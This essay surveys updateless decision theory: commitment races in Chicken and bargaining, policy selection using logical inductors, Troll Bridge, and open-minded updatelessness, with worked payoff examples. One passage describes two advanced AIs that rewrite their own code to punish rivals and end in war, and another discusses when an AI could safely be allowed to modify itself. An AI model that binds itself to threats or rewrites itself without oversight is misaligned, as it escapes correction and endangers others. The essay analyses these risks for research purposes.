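Agents may often learn about their opponents without meaning to, so a designer might instead fix in advance how an agent will respond to whatever it learns. Under full updatelessness, the agent uses its prior to compare complete policies, adopts the best one and never revises it. This ends the regress over flags because the policy already determines whether and how each fact the agent learns will affect its action.

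### What a fully updateless agent does

A fully updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, like the one that matched its button to the light, but it can't change its policy afterwards. Soto judges such designs by whether the agent would ever do better by binding itself. Agents that philosophers call sophisticated choosers expect to refuse the counterfactual mugger and plan around their refusal, and they never break a plan. But before the toss, a sophisticated chooser would pay up to $450 for a device that forced it to hand over the $100 on heads. A fully updateless agent doesn't need the device, because it will hand over the money anyway. Soto is fairly sure that no other kind of agent passes this test.

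The agent has to compare whole policies, not single responses. Abram Demski, who worked with Soto on updateless decision theory, distinguishes the two methods in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent will see either red or blue and must then hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is always worth $3. A stag is worth $10 if the agent would also have hunted stag on the other colour, and nothing otherwise. An agent that works out its response to each colour separately may choose the hare both times, because it is almost sure that it would choose the hare on the other colour. An agent that compares policies hunts stag on both colours, because that policy is worth $10.

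An essay called *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes updatelessness as one "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The essay leaves the details for later, and Kokotajlo has pointed out how hard they are to fill in. Someone who receives a threat has to imagine what they would have committed to beforehand. An imagined earlier self that knows such threats are likely may commit to giving in, while one that knows too little may make commitments that look stupid in retrospect. A program can avoid this guesswork by storing its actual prior when it starts up, but then everything it does depends on that prior.

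### No need to stay ignorant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who devised a related approach called timeless decision theory, objected when Soto described updateless agents as afraid to learn. In his view such an agent never needs to stay ignorant of anything, because for it learning is just reacting to news as its past self would have wanted. A critic may say that an agent that sees heads and pays the mugger has wasted $100 in the only world that exists. Yudkowsky denies that doing best in the world one turns out to be in was ever the principle of rational choice.

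Yudkowsky allowed one exception, that someone might punish the agent simply for having learned a fact. If a stranger fines everyone who has calculated the trillionth digit of pi, no policy for using the digit will recover the fine. But he thought anyone who imposed such a punishment would be worse off for it.

Soto accepted this and admitted that he had caricatured updateless agents by calling them scared. His concern was which responses the agent should allow itself. If its action depends on a fact, it can respond well in some situations, but in others people can exploit the dependence. The agent has to choose which responses to allow from its prior, before any experience can show which kind of situation it is in.

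In Chicken, one policy is to go straight whatever happens, and another is to swerve on learning that the other driver has committed to going straight. A driver who has chosen either policy can read a full report on her opponent without changing it. If she has chosen the first policy and learns from the report that her opponent will go straight too, she will still go straight, and they will crash.

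As Soto understands him, Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to have priors that let them avoid such outcomes. Soto doubts this because he thinks bargaining may be more like playing the board game Go against a copy of oneself than against a human. As a machine improves, it beats humans more easily, but it doesn't beat its copy more easily, because the copy improves too. Cleverer agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick each other out of a slightly larger share. They might still end up cooperating if the first ability grows faster, but Soto thinks that further assumption needs its own argument.

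### Bullies, cowards and races to commit

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) explains why agents might hurry to adopt a policy of going straight whatever happens. The post is about consequentialists, by which Kokotajlo means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo says they are both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to a credible threat even if it was made only because they were expected to give in. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do, so in Chicken the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

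In ordinary life, concern for reputation usually prevents this. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if that would invite much more bullying later. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, for this to work.

An agent gives in to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so it can move "first", regardless of clock time, by choosing before it has thought about the others. A slower thinker may even have the advantage. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human who knows that the other predicts perfectly, so she writes 9. The predictor foresees this, and the best it can do is write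 1. If it had been unable to predict her, she would have had less reason to write such a high number.

Kokotajlo's main example of a race that ends badly involves two advanced AIs. Each thinks about game theory for a while and then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn this about each other, and end up in all-out war.

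Both solutions are standard definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximises the product of what the two sides gain by making a deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. The two can give very different answers. Suppose that A and B have 100 tonnes of metal to divide, and get none if they disagree. A can use all of it, but B can use only 50 tonnes, and each side values every tonne it can use equally. The Nash solution gives each side 50 tonnes, because that maximises the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 tonnes and B about 33, because A could use twice as much as B. If each side follows the definition that favours it, each will think the other is a bully, even though both are asking for a share that a standard definition counts as fair.

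Kokotajlo expected readers to object that intelligent agents would never make such foolish commitments. He replied that they would want to commit before they were wise enough to avoid mistakes, because each gains by committing earlier than the rest, even though all would benefit if everyone learned more first. Another objection is that people today rarely make brutal threats or fight costly wars, but people find it hard to bind themselves, while an AI could alter its code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine what would have happened if she could have committed to it. He resolved to be updateless when he first heard of it, and is now glad that he wasn't able to commit to anything.

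One commenter pointed out that a commitment is useless if the other side never finds out about it. If a driver puts on a blindfold, the other driver gains nothing by throwing out their steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that the other driver can still see the blindfold, so putting it on is much like making a commitment. The blindfolded driver will act on her prior and hope that the other driver adjusts.

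### Two confident drivers

An invented example shows how sensible reasoning from a prior can cause a crash. As before, a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve and −10 in a crash. Each driver thinks the other is flexible with probability p and has otherwise already committed to going straight. A flexible driver swerves whether the opponent has committed or waits. A driver who waits will swerve against either type of opponent.

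| | Other driver is flexible (p) | Other driver has committed (1 − p) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to going straight | 1 | −10 | p − 10(1 − p) |
| Wait | 0 | −1 | −(1 − p) |

Committing is better when p − 10(1 − p) is greater than −(1 − p), which means that p must exceed 0.9.

Suppose both drivers put p at 0.95. Each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so each commits before learning anything about the other. They crash, and each loses 10. If both had waited, both would have swerved and lost nothing. Neither driver miscalculated, and each still did what her earlier self wanted after learning of the other's commitment.

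The prior might even have been reasonable for drivers in general. Suppose drivers meet at random and a share f of them commits, so p is 1 − f. Committing is the better choice as long as fewer than one driver in ten does it. At one in ten, committing and waiting are both worth −0.1 on average, and only one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash. If drivers could see how others were doing, no more of them would commit after about that point. But if every driver is fully updateless and starts with p at 0.95, every driver commits and the true value of p is zero. A policy of watching other drivers first would avoid this, but a driver with that prior expects it to do worse than committing now.

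StrivingForLegibility doubted that updateless agents could get into a race, since a race seems to require agents that handle true information badly. Another commenter added that an agent calculating its decision is only discovering what it was always going to do, so neither agent can decide first. Soto replied that neither agent knows in advance what its own reasoning will conclude. While still thinking, an agent may believe that going straight would make the other more likely to swerve, perhaps because the other is simulating it. If it thought the other's choice didn't depend on its own, it would have no reason to race. Each driver in the example believes that a flexible opponent would respond to her commitment, which is enough to give her a reason to race.

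### Racing to decide with less information

Demski had described the same difficulty before Kokotajlo's post. An updateless agent would like the option to move first in every game, since it could still choose to wait. It would like to announce its commitments before anyone else does, so that everyone else has to react to them, and to know in detail how they will react. This works well against an updateful opponent, because the opponent will choose the best response to whatever the updateless agent has committed to.

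When two updateless agents meet, each tries to work out how the other's behaviour depends on its own, without updating on what it finds. Demski called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". In Chicken, a driver who only has to choose an action has two options, but one who has to choose a response to each of 20 things she might learn has more than a million policies to choose from. She also has to choose sooner, and by simpler reasoning, so that the other driver can predict her choice and take it into account.

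Demski compared this to two people trying to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Ordinary players may also have to choose at the same time, but they can use past experience to guess what others will do. In most accounts of how players settle into a stable pattern, they learn by playing the game repeatedly or imagining that they do. The pattern they reach may not be a good one, but an agent that refuses to let experience affect its choice is less likely to find out which pattern the others are following.

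An updateless agent can coordinate with itself because the version that sees heads and the version that sees tails act on the same prior. This method doesn't extend to other agents. Some moral philosophers have suggested that separate people could agree similarly, by reasoning from behind a "veil of ignorance" as if they did not know their own circumstances. Demski asked how everyone could get behind the same veil. People who have lived in the same world for a long time usually have similar beliefs because they have learned from it. If they set aside everything they have learned, they have no reason to expect their remaining beliefs to match, and no way to check.

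### Crashing into a bully one time in eleven

StrivingForLegibility thought that a driver could learn about her opponent's commitment without yielding to it. In this proposal, the driver's program first tries to agree on a fair plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who goes straight. With these payoffs, the coin toss is worth 0 on average to each driver, the same as if both swerved. If the program finds that the opponent has already committed to going straight, it goes straight too with some probability r, set just high enough to make the opponent wish they had cooperated.

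The bully gets 1 if she swerves and −10 if she doesn't. If she resists with probability r, the bully's average payoff is 1 − 11r, which falls to zero when r is 1/11. Her own average is −1 − 9r, so resisting at that rate lowers her payoff from −1 to about −1.82.

| Chance that she goes straight | Bully's average payoff | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5% | 0.45 | −1.45 |
| 1 in 11 (about 9%) | 0 | −1.82 |
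| 10% | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| 100% | −10 | −10 |

Every bully gains if she always swerves. Always going straight deters bullies just as well as going straight 10 percent of the time, but she loses 10 instead of 1.9 against any bully who isn't deterred. StrivingForLegibility wanted her to go straight slightly more often than the break-even rate, so that the opponent does strictly worse by bullying than by cooperating.

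The opponent also has to be unable to predict her random choice. If she uses an ordinary random-number program and the opponent can run a copy of it, the opponent can find out when she will swerve and commit only then. Another commenter suggested a quantum source, which even an opponent with far more computing power couldn't predict.

Yudkowsky had proposed a similar response for the Ultimatum game, in which two players divide $10 and both get nothing if they disagree. Under his proposal, a player who considers $5 fair accepts a demand for $6 with probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then averages slightly less than $5, so they gain nothing by the demand, however early they committed to it. The responder averages about $3.33, instead of the $4 they would get by always accepting.

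This response would also make the quarrel over the metal less destructive. If B considers 50 tonnes fair and A insists on 67, B can accept slightly less than three-quarters of the time. They then fail to reach a deal about one time in four, whereas Kokotajlo's AIs would always fight.

### Why resist an opponent who will not yield

Soto asked why a driver would go straight after learning that her opponent is certain to do so. By then she can no longer influence her opponent's commitment, and by swerving she would lose 1 instead of an average of 1.82. He thought she would have to be doing it mainly because she valued fairness for its own sake or cared about situations that hadn't come about.

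StrivingForLegibility answered that choosing a decision procedure is itself a move in the game. In the earlier example of two programs that can read each other, Bob's program always goes straight because Alice's always yields. Her program should instead cap his average payoff at what he would get under the plan she considers fair, minus a small penalty if he departs from it. Within that limit, it should get her the highest payoff it can. Bob's best reply is then to follow her plan and make it obvious that he will.

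The argument depends on how many would-be bullies read Alice's program before they commit to going straight. Suppose she goes straight slightly more than one time in eleven. A would-be bully who has read her program won't commit, so both swerve and she gets 0. One who hasn't read it commits anyway, and she averages −1.82. If her program always yielded, she would get −1 against either kind. She therefore gains by resisting if more than 45 percent of would-be bullies read her program first. She has to estimate that share from her prior, before she meets any of them.

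StrivingForLegibility offered another reason to resist that applies even after the driver has learned of the commitment. She may exist only in the imagination of her opponent, who is trying to predict how the real driver would react. If so, her willingness to crash can persuade the opponent not to commit, which saves the real driver from losing 1. If she cares about the real driver as much as herself, the break-even point is the same as before, and she should resist if she thinks there is more than a 45 percent chance that she is imaginary.

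In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that separates these decisions. Two people live on an island. One always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The other can free himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. After he does, the first man forgets about the change one day and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The other refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the man to become someone who would refuse, but irrational for him to refuse. Soto's question is about the man's decision once he hears the threat over the coconut, whereas a designer writing a program faces his earlier decision about what kind of agent to create.

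Writing such a program is harder than it sounds. In the discussion of *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one commenter argued that an updateless agent should crash into a "formerly smart madman", so that smart opponents gain nothing by giving up the ability to swerve. The commenter then wrote a formal agent that takes the action for which it can prove the best payoff. A second commenter proposed going straight against it. The first commenter conceded that the agent would simulate this, prove that its opponent wouldn't swerve, and swerve itself. It would do so because it was updateful about its own proofs.

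Even if a designer gets this right, both sides can use the same strategy. Soto pointed out that an opponent could check which division Alice considers fair and punish her more the further it is from the one the opponent considers fair, which would give her a reason to adopt the opponent's view. Yudkowsky replied that sensible agents won't play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level takes $9 out of $10, and will refuse to reward anyone who tries. Soto accepted that agents could refuse, but saw no reason to expect most of them to share the notion of fairness that the refusal depends on.

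Suppose, for example, that Alice thinks both drivers should swerve, while Bob thinks he should have priority because he is taking someone to hospital. So his program goes straight, and hers treats him as a bully and goes straight 10 percent of the time. On average he gets −0.1 and she gets −1.9. This is far better than a certain crash, but each would have done better if both had swerved.

Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory, was less sure than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution even in principle. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's response to one particular game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution would need, without claiming to know how to derive one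 from first principles.

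## Choosing a policy early and revising it later

A fully updateless driver relies permanently on her prior, while an updateful one gives way to anyone who commits first. A designer can try a compromise by letting the agent think for a while, choose a policy, and then go on thinking. The agent chooses with better beliefs than it started with, but before it has worked out the facts that could harm it.

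### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

An agent that chooses a policy partway through its thinking needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't settled yet. A logical inductor supplies them by running something like a betting market, in which programs buy and sell shares in statements such as "the trillionth digit of pi is even". A share pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the inductor's probability for the statement.

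Suppose a share in "even" costs 50 cents, and one trader can quickly calculate that the digit is even. It can buy shares at a profit until the price nears $1. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader within a certain limit on computing time can exploit them forever. In the long run, the prices therefore reflect every pattern that a fast enough trader could find. A separate process keeps proving theorems, and traders that bet against a proven statement lose their money.

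These guarantees say almost nothing about the early prices, which may be nonsense.

### Choosing first and calculating afterwards

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes an agent that uses an inductor twice. Suppose it has time to run the inductor for n steps. It first runs it for a much smaller number, f(n). If n is a million and f is the logarithm to base 2, that is about 20 steps. With the probabilities it has at that point, it estimates how well it would do under each policy on a list, and it picks the best. It then runs the inductor for the full n steps and applies the policy to the result. In symbols, with Pₙ for the inductor's probabilities after n steps,

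chosen policy = the p with the highest E[ U | the agent follows p ], judged by the probabilities after f(n) steps

action = chosen policy (Pₙ)

The agent keeps any harmful facts in Pₙ, and its policy determines what it does with them. One policy on the list is to take whatever action looks best after n steps. An agent that picks this policy behaves updatefully, as it should when it has to match a button to a light. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent picks "pay" at the early stage if it can't yet calculate the digit.

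As with the sandbox, the early stage can have some information about the digit and still pick "pay", as long as it gives "even" a probability below 10 in 11.

The list of policies has to grow slowly, because when the list is long and the estimates are poor, the policy with the highest estimate will often be one that the agent has overrated. The agent also has to pick a policy at random now and then. Otherwise it might believe that taking a $10 note will cost it $10, take a $5 note instead every time, and never find out that it was wrong.

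### A strong agent and a weak predictor

Policy selection also handles a puzzle called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent can out-think the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expects the agent to leave behind the transparent box, which contains $1,000. Suppose the predictor has a minute to think and the agent has an hour. She can't follow all of the agent's reasoning, but she can form a good general idea of what such an agent does. The agent can repeat her minute of reasoning and find out exactly what she put in the box.

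Once an updateful agent knows whether the opaque box is full or empty, it takes both boxes, because doing so gains it an extra $1,000 either way. The predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

Now suppose the agent chooses its policy after one second. The predictor has time to repeat that second of reasoning and see which policy results, so the contents of the opaque box depend on the policy. At that point the agent can't yet work out what is in the box, but it can see that a policy of taking only the opaque box leads to $1 million and a policy of taking both leads to $1,000, so it picks the first. By the end of the hour the agent knows that the million is there, and it still leaves the $1,000 behind.

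This approach fails if the agent waits ten minutes before it chooses. By then it has repeated the predictor's reasoning, so it treats the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes.

An agent that chooses its policy early can also adapt it to how the predictor works. Suppose she fills the box whenever she is at least 95 percent sure that the agent will take only that box. The best policy is then to take both boxes slightly less than 5 percent of the time, for an average of almost $1,000,050. If she instead puts in an amount proportional to her confidence, the agent loses $10,000 and gains $10 for each percentage point of probability that it takes both boxes, so it should never take both.

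Sometimes an agent cannot choose its policy early enough. Demski describes a creator who examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. It will choose a policy of planting only if it chooses before it can tell that it exists. But it may know that it exists from the beginning if the designer has written facts about it into its starting assumptions or connected it to a camera.

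### How early is early enough

The function f sets how updateless the agent is. If f(n) is close to n, the agent learns nearly everything before it chooses a policy and is almost fully updateful. If f(n) is very small, the agent chooses with beliefs that are barely better than guesses. Demski called the method a "dirty trick" because it depends on a good choice of f but includes no way to find one.

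Suppose an agent needs ten seconds of thought before its beliefs about money and muggers make any sense. If the mugger uses a digit that takes an hour to calculate, the agent can choose its policy at any time between ten seconds and an hour. There is no suitable time if the digit takes only a second, because the agent could calculate it before its beliefs make sense. The designer could make the agent choose within that second, but it would then choose every other policy with senseless beliefs too. As Demski put it, an agent that accepts muggings over easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

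In the discussion of the post, Richard Ngo asked why the agent couldn't add an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early stage's beliefs, which would then decide how to use the final ones. Soto, who had tried this with Demski, replied that extra stages give more protection against harmful facts, but also give the earliest stage more control, and that stage makes the silliest decisions. The designer still has to decide how early that stage should be.

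Another commenter suggested that the agent could look for muggings at the very start and decide at once how to handle them. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging.

The choice of f can also restart the commitment race, because each designer has a reason to make their agent choose its policy before the others do. Demski expected games between such agents to go very differently if they chose at different times, but he did not know how.

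In one puzzle, Troll Bridge, no choice of f seems to help. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge. But if the agent is crossing only because it picked a policy at random, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that if it crosses, the bridge will blow up. It would then cross only at random, so the troll would blow up the bridge and the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, an agent that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can prove the statement itself. So the agent proves that crossing is disastrous and refuses to cross, even if it began by believing that the bridge was safe.

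With a smaller f, the early stage takes longer to find the proof. But f has to keep growing for the agent to improve, so the early stage will eventually find it. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, doubted it. If the argument is right, choosing a policy early isn't a general defence against harmful reasoning.

### Why the early stage can't simply know no mathematics

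A designer could avoid choosing f by building an early stage that stays ignorant of every mathematical fact, however long it runs. One candidate is a universal inductor, a logical inductor that receives no theorems. It learns about a theory only when someone asks what follows if certain statements are true. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a write-up of a discussion with Demski, works through what happens when such an inductor meets the mugger.

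Withholding theorems from the inductor doesn't stop it from predicting a distant digit of pi. If it sees enough of the early digits, it gives a high probability to the distant digit's true value, because the digits of pi follow a simple rule and the inductor takes account of simple rules.

The agent still does fairly well against the mugger. If the digit is even, the agent would have to pay, so it adopts the policy of refusing and doesn't give up money for the sake of a world it knows to be impossible. If the digit is odd, it adopts the policy of paying if the digit is even, which it is almost certain will cost it nothing, and it collects the reward.

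But this depends on how the mugger imagines the digit being different. The inductor's traders calculate pi in every way a fast program can. Some use standard methods, some work on encrypted numbers, and some check their own results and report an error if anything has changed. To fake the digit consistently, the mugger would have to change other parts of mathematics to match, then whatever depends on those, until she had changed all of it.

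Suppose she changes only the calculations she can recognise. The digit is odd, and she wants to know what two agents would do if it were even. One agent calculates pi in ways she doesn't recognise, so even in her imagined world it concludes that the digit is odd, realises that somebody is imagining it, and pays. The other uses a standard method, which she alters, so it believes that the digit is even and refuses to pay. She rewards only the first agent, purely because of how the two calculate pi. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair, and that an agent can deal with hard cases through policy selection, though not in a principled way.

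The same essay partly answers the question of when to choose a policy. Suppose the agent is asked to pay $1 if a bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it receives $2, provided that it would have paid on 0. Before learning this bit, the agent can look at an auxiliary bit, which matches the first 75 percent of the time. If the agent always pays when asked, it expects to gain 50 cents. If it looks at the auxiliary bit first and agrees to pay only when that bit is 1, it expects to gain 62.5 cents.

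Looking helps because the predictor leaves the auxiliary bit as it is when she imagines the other bit coming out differently. If she imagined both bits changing, the agent would do better to choose its policy before looking. So an agent should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed before choosing its policy. The proof is Good's, with policies in place of actions, and it doesn't quite cover logical inductors, which don't follow classical probability theory. An agent that uses this rule also has to know what the predictor will hold fixed, and it may meet several predictors who hold different things fixed.

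### Knowing a fact without using it to choose

Policy selection keeps the early stage ignorant by giving it too little time. In March 2024, a commenter replying to Soto argued that the agent doesn't need to be ignorant. It can already know what a predictor has done, as long as it doesn't use that knowledge while choosing a policy for how to respond. It can then use the knowledge to apply that policy. In the puzzle with the weak predictor, the agent would look into the opaque box, see the million, and still take only that box.

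On this view the agent orders its reasoning so that others can follow the part they need to predict, rather than trading off updating against not updating. The weak predictor can follow a short argument that makes no use of her own decision, but not an hour of reasoning.

This improves on Soto's description of an agent that is scared to learn, but the regress over flags remains. An agent that leaves a known fact out of its choice of policy is setting its top flag from its prior. The commenter accepts the updateless side of the dilemma and explains that it has smaller drawbacks than it seems to, because the agent keeps the fact and can use it everywhere else. The agent still has to choose which facts to leave out, and it needs a reliable way to leave them out. Demski's agent has one, because its early stage finishes before anything has calculated the fact.

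Demski also thought that sorting facts into ones to ignore and ones to use was too crude. An agent might want to respond to a fact in one way but not in another. Unlike a simple ignore-or-use label, a policy can specify this.

### Letting the early stage learn too

Once Demski's agent has chosen a policy for a problem, it can't reconsider. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* notes that a clever policy might study other policies and copy the better ones, but nothing guarantees that the early stage will pick a clever one. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow without conflicting with its earlier self, and he doubted that his approach would produce one.

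Soto proposed a looser arrangement, which he called slow-learning policy selection. A small agent that thinks only briefly recommends policies to a big agent that thinks much longer. The small agent also learns, but far more slowly. If it favours paying the mugger, the big agent will keep paying for a long time, though the small agent may eventually change its mind. Soto thought this describes real agents better than complete updatelessness does. People, for instance, often want to punish a wrongdoer even when punishment can no longer do any good, but they don't stick to every plan they once made.

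Demski worked out a similar idea in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which begins with a mugger who comes back every week. She tossed a coin once, at the start, and the agent lost. Each week she asks for $100 and explains that if the coin had fallen the other way, she would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week it would have handed over the money. An updateless agent keeps paying forever, because the calculation is the same every week. Demski expects many readers to feel, by the hundredth week, that they are wasting money on a world that never existed.

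He then describes a rule called Eventual Learning, under which the agent always chooses its policy with out-of-date beliefs, but uses later ones as time passes. Suppose that each week it uses the beliefs it held a tenth of the way to that week, so in week 50 it uses its beliefs from week 5. If it saw the result of the coin toss in week 1, it starts to take it into account in week 10, so it pays nine times.

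| When the agent takes the coin into account | Total it pays if the coin falls against it | Total it receives otherwise | Expected total before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Week 10 | $900 | $90,000 | $44,550 |
| Week 100 | $9,900 | $990,000 | $490,050 |

The agent's original beliefs imply that slower learning is better and never learning is best. The agent would therefore like to bind itself to keep paying, so it fails Soto's test.

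Demski would let the agent learn anyway because its original beliefs may contain a lot of nonsense. He imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50 percent chance that it will find itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards reward any agent that would behave updatefully on Earth. Suppose the reward is $2,000, and on Earth the agent will face the ordinary mugging, which is worth $450 to an agent that pays. Under the prior, paying is worth $225 and refusing is worth $1,000. The agent therefore refuses to pay on Earth, even after it has seen that there are no lizards. The usual claim that updateless agents pay the mugger assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes.

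An agent that learns with a delay can get both cases right. After enough weeks, even its out-of-date beliefs include the fact that it lives on Earth, so it stops trying to please the lizards. If the mugger tosses a new coin each week, the latest toss is too recent for those beliefs to include, so the agent pays. The rule fails when the harmful fact is old or the useful one is new. Demski used the rule to show that an updateless agent may refuse to learn in ways that look bad, but did not insist on it as a requirement of rationality.

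Demski expected a critic to reply that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. He answered that we don't know exactly what our prior is, or which one we ought to have. Suppose people build an AI to follow the human prior, and they have narrowed this down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and stop using the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position about their own prior.

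### Discovering a possibility the prior left out

An agent's prior can include a possibility it shouldn't, such as Lizard World, or leave out one that matters. *Open-minded updatelessness* concerns awareness growth, which happens when an agent comes to consider something its prior did not contain, as when a player learns of a rule in the middle of a board game. Ordinary updating can't handle this, because if someone is certain that one of two possibilities is true, no amount of updating will give any probability to a third.

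A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan. This isn't always possible, since the new rule may forbid the planned move. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with, given everything it is now aware of. It then follows whichever policy consistent with its past actions looks best from that revised prior.

The post illustrates this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. He can predict her perfectly and normally chooses his best response to her policy, so he swerves if she would go straight whatever he did, and goes straight if she would swerve on seeing him do so. Alice therefore plans to go straight in every case. She hasn't considered that he might be "crazy", meaning that he goes straight whatever her policy is.

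She then sees him go straight, and the possibility occurs to her. With the payoffs used earlier (1 for winning, −1 for giving way, −10 for a crash), her two policies compare as follows:

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy one | Average if 50% are crazy | Average if 10% are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight whatever happens | 1 | −10 | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| Swerve on seeing him go straight | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

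A closed-minded Alice goes straight and crashes. If an open-minded Alice decides she should have given the crazy type a probability of 50 percent, she swerves. If she settles on 10 percent, she also goes straight and crashes, because going straight was the better policy under that revised prior. An updateful driver would swerve in both cases. The open-minded Alice's threshold for swerving is a probability of 2/11, or about 18 percent.

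So the result depends on how Alice revises her prior, which the post largely leaves open. She could treat the two types as equally likely because she has no reason to favour either. More realistically, she could ask what processes produce drivers and how often they would produce crazy ones. Some philosophers recommend that an agent keep its old probabilities in the same proportions when it adds a new possibility. If Alice had thought rain twice as likely as snow, she would still think so after learning that hail was possible. Others object that becoming aware of a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones.

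### Can others exploit an open mind?

A normal predictor may notice that Alice changes her mind when she discovers the crazy type. He can then go straight so that she thinks he might be crazy and swerves. He gets 1 and she gets −1. If Alice were closed-minded, he would have swerved instead.

*Open-minded updatelessness* also describes an agent that revises its policy only if nobody could exploit the revision. In this game, that agent behaves like the closed-minded one and crashes into crazy drivers. The post therefore argues for accepting some exploitation. If half of all predictors are crazy, Alice loses 1 by always giving way and 4.5 on average by never doing so.

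Kokotajlo objected in the discussion that this brings back the commitment race. An agent can adopt a strategy that nobody has thought of, and when the others discover it, they revise their priors and give way. A co-author replied that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy drivers from the start, since she would have wanted to swerve then too. Others gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo answered that the same is true of anyone who gives in to threats. If they had known from the start that somebody would threaten them, they would have planned to give in, but they would still have been better off if nobody had expected them to.

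Another commenter thought that Alice should have given some probability from the start to the possibility that all her specific ideas about the predictor were wrong. The co-author agreed that this would prevent some bad commitments. But it doesn't settle what she should do once a specific new possibility occurs to her.

Alice's best choice depends on whether the behaviour of people like her affects how many drivers are crazy. Suppose that 5 percent of drivers would be crazy in any case, and that another 45 percent make themselves crazy only because they expect others to give way. If Alice would always go straight, she meets only the 5 percent and gets 0.45 on average. If she gives way, she gets −1. An open-minded Alice who realises this will go straight, because her revised prior accounts for the effect of her behaviour on other drivers. If she notices only that half the drivers she meets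 are crazy, she will swerve, as the drivers who made themselves crazy expected.

A commenter on Soto's first post defended open-mindedness on similar grounds. If an agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would harm it, it can stop by following its own rule. If it knows of no such reason, assuming that one exists would be arbitrary. Soto thought that open-mindedness doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and strategic strength, and is only a way to explore which partial commitments look good given what people now know about games. The example supports him, because Alice gains by revising her policy against drivers who would have been crazy anyway, but loses by revising it against drivers who are counting on her to do so. Even Kokotajlo thought that the approach might help somewhat, because a familiar move would change an opponent's current beliefs but not the reconstructed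 prior.

### Wrong about mathematics for ever

Open-mindedness adds missing possibilities to a prior, but an agent may also have given the wrong probabilities to possibilities it did consider. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that updateless theories push consistency with one's earlier self too far. These theories differ on how early that self should be. In the strongest version, the agent acts on commitments it would have made before it existed, in case someone studied its code before deciding whether to create it. At that point it knew nothing about the universe. If it must also keep its early beliefs about logic, it may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

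The essay's alternative is an agent that uses everything it knows now to decide what to commit to from now on. It starts with evidential decision theory and rewrites itself whenever a commitment looks worthwhile. If it expects to meet the counterfactual mugger, it commits before the coin toss to paying. It doesn't try to work out what an ignorant earlier self would have wanted, so it would refuse to pay in a mugging that depends on the second decimal digit of pi, which it has always known.

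This agent gives up the gains from commitments it never had a chance to make, and in return it can't be held to beliefs it has already corrected. But if it can rewrite itself from the start, it may make lasting commitments while it still knows almost nothing. The essay accepts that giving a newborn agent this power is unsafe unless someone can undo the changes and restart it, but expresses the hope that an agent that has matured first will make only sensible changes. The designer would then have to decide how long to wait before allowing the agent to rewrite itself, which is the same choice Demski left open by not specifying f.

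## When a solution for one prior is good enough

However long a designer waits before letting an agent choose its policy, the agent will base that choice on the beliefs it has at the time. Soto and StrivingForLegibility came to agree that no acceptable design can protect an agent from harmful facts under every possible set of beliefs, but that one might protect an agent with suitable beliefs. This partial solution could work if harmful facts are few, the agent can recognise or foresee them, other agents' commitments are compatible with its own, and it starts out willing to think about those agents.

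### Priors that no design can rescue

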